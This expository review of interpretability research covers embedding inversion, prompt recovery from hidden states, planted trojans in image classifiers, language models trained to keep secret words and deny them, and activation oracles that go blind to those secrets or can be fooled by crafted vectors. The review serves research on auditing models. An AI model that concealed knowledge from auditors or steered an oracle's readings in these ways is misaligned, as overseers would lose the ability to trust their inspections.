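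The check requires access to the encoder. Someone who has only a collection of its vectors might be able to use vec2vec, which translates vectors between encoders without paired texts, to convert them into those of an encoder that already has an inverter. Errors in the translation would add to those of the inverter.

### Turning an edit into a sentence

An inverter can also help to interpret a change to a representation. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, encode a text s, edit its vector with a function f, and invert the result:

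s′ = enc⁻¹( f( enc(s) ) ).

The difference between s and s′ should show in words what the edit changed. The test used short biographies, the GTR-base encoder and a version of vec2text trained for the purpose. One edit, LEACE, changes the vectors as little as possible while making it impossible for a linear classifier to tell men's biographies from women's. Another, MiMiC, shifts and rescales one group's vectors to match the other group's mean and spread. In one dimension, if the men's values have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 and the women's have mean −1 and standard deviation 2, MiMiC turns a man's value of 3 into −1 + 2 × (3 − 2) = 1.

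Human readers confirmed that MiMiC usually had the intended effect. Editing from female to male raised the share of biographies they judged to be about men from 3% to 82%, and editing from male to female raised the share they judged to be about women from 10% to 86%. Erasing gender with LEACE did not produce neutral text, as readers judged 66% of the women's biographies to be about men after the edit. An English biography can hardly avoid pronouns, so the inverter probably had to use gendered words even when the vector no longer clearly specified a gender.

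The edits changed more than names and pronouns. In edits from male to female, "Dr." often became "Ms.", and words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more common. A stronger version of MiMiC turned a male lawyer with a varied practice into a woman who practised family law, including child custody. Avitan and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the encoder links gender with subtle cues beyond pronouns.

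However, even without an edit, the inverter sometimes altered numbers and places or paraphrased the text. Its reconstructions were also more predictable to a language model than the originals. A classifier trained on the reconstructions named people's professions correctly 82% of the time, compared with 86% for one trained on the originals. Avitan and colleagues compare word frequencies after an edit with those in unedited reconstructions to exclude changes that the inverter makes to every text.

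It doesn't remove all of the inverter's influence. Suppose female lawyers in the biographies practise family law more often than male ones. MiMiC matches the averages of the two groups, so its edit may include a shift towards family law, much as the map in the cow example included grass. But the inverter was also trained on these biographies, so it could add family law by itself once the vector indicated a woman. Repeating the test with an inverter trained on biographies without this correlation would help separate the two explanations.

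*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) avoids the inverter for models that generate text. A language model can choose each word by adding random noise to every word's score and picking the word with the highest total. If "he" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, and "she" has 1.0 and 0.5, the totals are 2.3 and 1.5, so the model writes "he". If an edit to the model swaps the two scores but the noise stays the same, the totals become 1.3 and 2.5, and it writes "she". Because the noise is fixed, any difference between the two texts results from the edit. But one changed word alters the context for all later words, so some of the differences can be indirect effects.

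### Different prompts, different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts give a transformer language model different final vectors at the last token. If different prompts often produced the same hidden state, these methods would have a firm limit.

The proof relies on the model's operations being real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is then an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues show how to choose weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere.

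Suppose a model has a single weight θ and represents one prompt as θ and another as θ². The two are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, which has probability zero for a random θ. But if the model represents them as max(0, θ) and max(0, 2θ), they are equal for every negative θ. The theorem does not cover this case because max(0, y) has a kink at 0 and so is not analytic.

The theorem also assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, training has zero probability of producing weights that give two different prompts the same representation. Someone could still choose such weights deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

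Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the proof does not strictly apply to a running model. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found none. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-token vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, well above their collision threshold of one millionth. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model. Compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits did not produce any either.

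The theorem is compatible with the general rule that a network's operations lose information, because it covers only the finite set of vectors that come from actual prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not strictly invertible, since operations such as normalisation can map different vectors to the same one. A search that isn't restricted to the embeddings of actual tokens can therefore still find other vectors with the same output.

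### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the input text. It requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens there until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

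Recovering the tokens in order makes the search manageable. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt needs at most about a million trials, whereas the number of possible prompts of that length has 95 digits. SIPIT recovered every token of 100 such prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when it tried candidates in random order. An earlier method that uses gradients to search for prompts recovered none. SIPIT also recovered all 50 test prompts from each of two larger models with weights compressed to 4 bits, after trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

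Under the theorem, the last token's state alone identifies the prompt. These tests support a weaker claim, because SIPIT also uses the states at all earlier positions, each of which has its own token as a direct input. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

### What exact recovery leaves unexplained

A recovered prompt shows that the hidden states contain enough information to identify it, but not which parts of it affect the model's answer. Suppose the hidden state is a single number,

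h = t + 0.001c,

where t is 1 for a question about France and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the prompt contains a comma. The four combinations give 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, so anyone who knows the formula can recover both facts exactly. But if the later layers in effect only check whether h is above 0.5, the comma has no influence on the answer.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. That follows from their theorem, but the information may be in a form that neither the probe nor the rest of the model can use. Similarly, a file's digital fingerprint in practice identifies one file, and someone with a list of candidates can find the right one by computing their fingerprints, but the fingerprint doesn't help answer questions about what the file says.

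Finding out which parts of a prompt matter requires changing them and observing the effect. For some of their prompts, Thompson and colleagues replaced each token with 32 alternatives and measured how much the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on the last few tokens, while one in layer 17 also depended on earlier ones.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applies the same approach inside the model. It edits word vectors to indicate that the words are inside or outside a relative clause, leaves the rest of each vector unchanged, and lets the model continue. If the model's predictions then change as English grammar requires, it uses that information. Avitan and colleagues' rewritten biographies would also need such a test, because they can show what an edit means without showing that the encoder's vector influences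 any later decision in that way.

If an edit based on a probe doesn't change the network's output, the result is harder to interpret. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, 2022) point out that a network may store the same property in two neurons. If the probe reads one and the later layers use the other, the edit has no effect even though the network uses the property. They hide random parts of the representation while training the probe, so that it has to learn every copy.

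## Testing both approaches on models with known contents

Researchers can't score an interpretation of an ordinary network because nobody knows the right answer. Instead, they train a network to contain something they have chosen, such as a hidden rule or a secret word, and check whether a method reveals it.

### Triggers hidden in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. Four triggers were small patches pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley, four were styles that changed the look of the whole image, and four were everyday objects. To plant the rule for forks, for example, the researchers changed the labels of some training photographs containing a fork to "cicada"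 and trained the network further. Patches and styles then produced the wrong answer in 82% to 100% of test images, and objects in 31% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The study first tested 16 attribution methods on images containing a trigger patch and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. Even this test was easy, because it supplied images containing the trigger, and a user who already has such images can just look at how the network classifies them.

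Methods that generate images don't need such pictures. Casper and colleagues compared nine of them, including two new ones. For each trojan, 100 people per method looked at ten generated images and picked the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, they recognised it in about 42% of cases (0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49).

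No method worked for the four styles. If people only guessed on those, the best method averaged about 67% on the other eight, well above its 49% average across all twelve.

The prior made a large difference. Feature visualisations that searched over an image's coarse and fine components were among the least useful. When a small network drew the image instead, visualisations of the same class score were among the most useful, as were methods that search for patches that fool the classifier. Pictures of the inner neurons that contributed most to the wrong class helped less than pictures of the class score itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so pictures of individual neurons mostly distract. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the highest average, but the lead over the best single method was not statistically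 significant.

### Finding triggers that the organisers kept secret

The same group then ran a contest, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). One entry beat the 49% record by fine-tuning an image generator to generate patches that fool the classifier. Contestants also had to identify four more triggers, which were kept secret and were all everyday objects. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

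One of the two perfect entries, Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, combines a fitted map with a gradient. A linear map W carries CLIP's vector t for a phrase into the studied network's activation space. If g is the gradient of a class score with respect to the activation, then

sensitivity = (Wt) · g

estimates how much the score rises when the activation moves slightly towards the phrase. Many phrases will have a high sensitivity for good reasons, so TextCAVs subtracts the sensitivity of an ordinary network. Suppose the score for "drum" has a sensitivity of 5 to "drumstick" in both networks, but its sensitivity to "carrot" is 3 in the network with the trojan and 0.5 in the ordinary one. The differences are 0 and 2.5, so "carrot" comes first. A carrot was in fact the secret trigger for "drum".

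This is a good result for a method that needs so little compute, especially as Moayeri and colleagues had found that mapping CLIP's text vectors into the studied model worked less well than mapping in the other direction. But the trigger has to be on the list of phrases, which a language model generated, and the automated version needs an ordinary network for comparison, which someone auditing a single network may not have.

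Across the two studies, some methods helped people find every patch trigger and every object trigger, but finding style triggers remains unsolved. Styles may be too hard for current methods to draw, or people may not recognise a style as a trigger even when they see it.

### Comparing altered networks with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, ask for less. A method passes if its pictures for an altered network merely look different from its pictures for normal networks. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seeds, and collected 24 altered ones. For each photograph, they computed

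A = (average distance from the altered network's picture to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance between two normal networks' pictures),

using a measure of distance that agrees well with human judgement. If the two averages are 0.6 and 0.4, A is 1.5. A method detects an altered network if its average A over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than that of every normal network.

All five methods in the study detected nearly all of the ten starkly altered networks, such as those trained on very noisy images. But most of these networks are noticeably less accurate, so a user could find them without a visualisation. The table shows how many of the other 14 networks each method detected. Caricatures are images that a search produces to match an activation's direction, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

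| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Class number printed on training images (4) | Faces blurred in training (1) | One class missing from training (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A second test used 40 ordinary images and 40 that the altered network handles abnormally, such as images with a backdoor's trigger, and checked whether A was higher for the abnormal ones. Integrated gradients had detected only one of the six backdoored networks when given ordinary photographs, but now distinguished the trigger images almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Caricatures had detected all six networks, but did little better than chance on this test for most layers. The gradient methods therefore seem to work well when given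 the right input, but finding that input is the hard part in practice.

Guided backpropagation detected every backdoor with an AUROC of 1.00, although its maps often resemble the output of an edge detector. Denain and Steinhardt compared each map with normal networks' maps of the same image, so edges that appear in all of them have little effect on the result. Casper and colleagues judged each map by itself, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

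Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy. Real networks differ in more than their random seeds, and half of the backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training data. Failing a test is therefore strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, but passing means little. The tests with missing classes may be an exception. Other classes use most of the same features, so removing one class out of 1,000 may hardly change what a network learns, leaving little for a method to detect.

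### Language models that keep a secret

The equivalent test for language models uses a model that has learned something but does not state it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, named after the party game Taboo, in which the model has learned a secret word that does not appear even in its training data. Methods that use only the model's outputs and methods that use its activations both recovered the word. Karvonen and colleagues later tested their Activation Oracles on secret-word models of this kind.

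A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added the other two kinds of secret that Karvonen and colleagues used, the encoded instruction and the user's gender. All the models learned to deny their secret when asked directly. On tasks that require the secret, they did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompt, so the training had taught them the secrets.

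To compare methods fairly, Cywiński and colleagues gave each method's output to a small language model, which had to guess the secret. The model got one guess for the word or the gender and five for the encoded instruction. For the encoded instructions, they chose a model that cannot decode the string by itself.

One of the internal methods was the logit lens, which supplied the guesser with the top words from a middle layer. Another used the units of a sparse autoencoder, ranked by

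score = (average activation in the prompt) × log(1 / how often the unit is active in general).

A unit with an average activation of 2 that is active half the time scores 1.4, while one with an average activation of 1 that is active one time in a thousand scores 6.9. This scoring keeps units for grammar and other common features off the top of the list.

Both methods consistently helped the guesser, but methods based on a much simpler trick did best in all three settings. The trick is to have the model complete a reply that begins "My secret is:". One variation has the model write the user's side of the conversation, on the theory that training a model to keep a secret mainly affects how it writes as the assistant.

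This weakens the case for internal methods if the aim is just to extract a secret, because the trick requires no access to activations. But the models had been trained to refuse direct requests, and may have had little training in refusing to continue a reply that someone else had begun. Internal methods would be more useful on a model that also resists this trick, provided that training it to resist doesn't change how it stores the secret.

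Another weakness of the Taboo models as a test is that a reader can sometimes guess the word from the hints, so naming it doesn't always require information beyond the model's output.

### Oracles that become blind to the secret

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that oracles trained on a model's own activations were worse at reading that model than an oracle trained on a different model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative versions gave hints, while strict versions mostly refused to. They trained an oracle on each version's activations and a base oracle on the original model's activations, using the same questions and answers for every oracle.

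They recorded activations while the models gave hints, refused, thought about the word without revealing it, answered unrelated questions, or processed fixed replies such as "I understand." Fixed replies contain no clue to the word, so an oracle cannot work it out from the text. They then asked each oracle for the secret word. The table shows the results for cooperative models trained only on Taboo conversations, averaged over the five words and the recording conditions.

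| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on strict models, and the gaps between them were smaller. Training on the matching model still gave no reliable advantage. The base oracle's 94% is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for secret words in Gemma. The models, words and prompts all differed, so a percentage from one such test is a poor guide to the result of another.

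The failure is largely specific to the hidden word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon" and gave hints, the base oracle gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. For the oracle trained on the leaf model, the figures were 0.011 and 0.239, so "leaf" lost 82% of its probability and "moon" 25%. For the one trained on the moon model, they were 0.069 and 0.143, so "moon" lost 55% and "leaf" lost nothing. (The paper also claims that the second oracle gives "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", which its own numbers contradict. The comparison with the base oracle is what supports the finding.)

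One possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that an oracle learns to ignore any feature that is always present, and so acquires an invariance in the sense of the first section. Suppose activations score 0 along a "leaf" direction in the original model and 3 in the model that hides "leaf", whatever the text is about. An oracle trained on the second model would learn to treat 3 as normal, because a constant value never helps it answer a training question. When someone asks for the secret word, the 3 would not stand out, although a 3 along the "moon" direction would.

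Consistent with this, the blind spot was weaker when the oracle's activations came from a model trained on an equal mix of Taboo and ordinary conversations. In the two-word test, "leaf" lost 28% of its probability with this model, instead of 82%.

### Where the word gets lost

Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the word is present in the oracle's own activations but fails to reach the answer. Linear probes on a late layer identified the hidden word about equally well in the blinded oracles and the base oracle, with 93% to 94% accuracy when the studied models gave hints. But when the researchers applied the logit lens to the same layer, the median rank of "leaf" in the vocabulary was 3 for the base oracle and 8,788 for the oracle trained on the leaf model.

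The probe result is weaker than it looks because the activations came from only ten models, two for each word, and examples from all ten appeared in both the training and test data. A probe that distinguished the ten models by some other peculiarity would score just as well without detecting the word. The paper raises this objection about its probes on the studied models, and the objection applies here too.

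Intervening on the oracles' weights gives better evidence. Each oracle is the original Qwen3-8B plus learned adjustments to its weights, which the researchers can remove from a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the blinded word by a factor of 1.5 to 3, for example from 0.13 to about 0.37 for "wave". The information must therefore have reached those layers. It is less certain that these layers suppress one word in particular, because each figure comes from only 20 recordings and the researchers did not check whether the same removal also makes other words more likely.

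The blinded oracles gave little sign that anything was wrong. On strict models, oracles trained on a secret-keeping model were far more certain of their answers than the base oracle but did no better. So keeping only the answers that an oracle repeats, as Bauer and colleagues recommend, would probably not catch this error.

The study covers one model and five words, but it gives a good reason to read a fine-tuned model with an oracle trained on the original. It also raises a question about the audit with natural language autoencoders, whose readers were trained on the misaligned model itself. If something is present in every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add it each time, so the description doesn't have to mention it.

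### Searching for activations that convince an oracle

Planted secrets mostly test whether an oracle misses something. *Dreaming Vectors*, a blog post about a project of roughly 20 hours, looks for the opposite error, in which an oracle reports something that isn't there. It turns the backward approach on the reading model. The author chooses a question and a one-word answer, starts from a random vector v, and adjusts v by gradient descent to reduce

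L = max(0, −log p − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²,

where p is the probability that the oracle gives the chosen answer. The first term reaches zero when p is about 99%. The second keeps v close to length 1 for numerical reasons, since the oracle uses only its direction.

The author asked the oracle which group of animals the model was thinking about, and searched for a vector that made the oracle answer "bird". When asked for five animals without the vector, Gemma 2 9B named an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With 300 times the vector added to its activations, it named a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren.

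A second search added a penalty for changing the model's final activations on neutral prompts. The resulting vector was just as effective at getting the intended answer from the oracle, but when it was used to steer the model at the same strength, the model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times that strength, the output became incoherent but still contained no birds. The average squared change in the final activations was 1.5, compared with 52 for the first vector. The author repeated the experiment three times with the same outcome.

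So an oracle can assign a very high probability to an activation being about birds when the activation does nothing to make the model talk about birds. It is harder to say that this reading is wrong, because nobody knows what a vector from such a search "really" contains. The search also returns vectors that the model may never produce, much as feature visualisation returns images unlike any photograph. The experiment shows that false readings exist, but not how common they are on real activations. They would matter most if someone trained a model to get particular readings from an oracle, because the training could find such vectors too.

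The second search worked reliably only for birds. Even the first kind of vector steered the model as intended only about 40% of the time, by the author's rough estimate, and the vector for a male user had to be subtracted instead of added. When steering does work, it suggests that the oracle responds to directions that the model itself uses. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma, so the search may just find vectors that make any copy of Gemma output "bird". The author considers this unlikely because the oracle receives the vector at a much earlier layer than the one used for steering, and notes that an oracle built on a different model would settle the question.

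The vectors were also nearly perpendicular to steering vectors computed in the usual way from contrasting prompts, with cosines mostly below 0.05. The author found this puzzling, but the two kinds of vector could work partly through the same direction. At a strength of 300, a vector with a cosine of 0.05 still adds 15 units along the usual direction.

### How planted contents differ from learned ones

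Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so real faults may be much harder to find than planted ones. Their own results suggest that the strength of this link is not the only thing that affects how easily a trojan is found. Nobody found the style triggers, which worked on most images, but four of the five contest entries identified a chair as a secret trigger even though it changed the network's answer only 18% of the time.

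Secrets planted in language models raise a similar concern, because a few hundred training examples on one topic can bias all of a model's activations, which would make internal methods look better than they are. Cywiński and colleagues therefore mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations when training the models with a secret word or a secret gender. Bersia and Gaintseva mixed in at most an equal number. When their models answered unrelated questions, such as sums, a probe on a middle layer identified the hidden word with 99% accuracy. The probe may have picked up differences between the individual models rather than between the words, but either way, planting the secrets had changed the models' activations on unrelated questions.

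Knowledge from ordinary training probably leaves no such constant trace. For example, a model that can name the capital of France probably doesn't represent Paris while doing arithmetic, so a method that relies on a constant trace would miss that knowledge. A constant trace also seems the most likely cause of the oracles' blind spot, so the blind spot may be rarer outside these experiments. The most successful methods for images compared the altered network with a normal one, and the best oracle had been trained on the original model. If a model acquires a hidden habit gradually during its main training, there may be no clean copy for either purpose.
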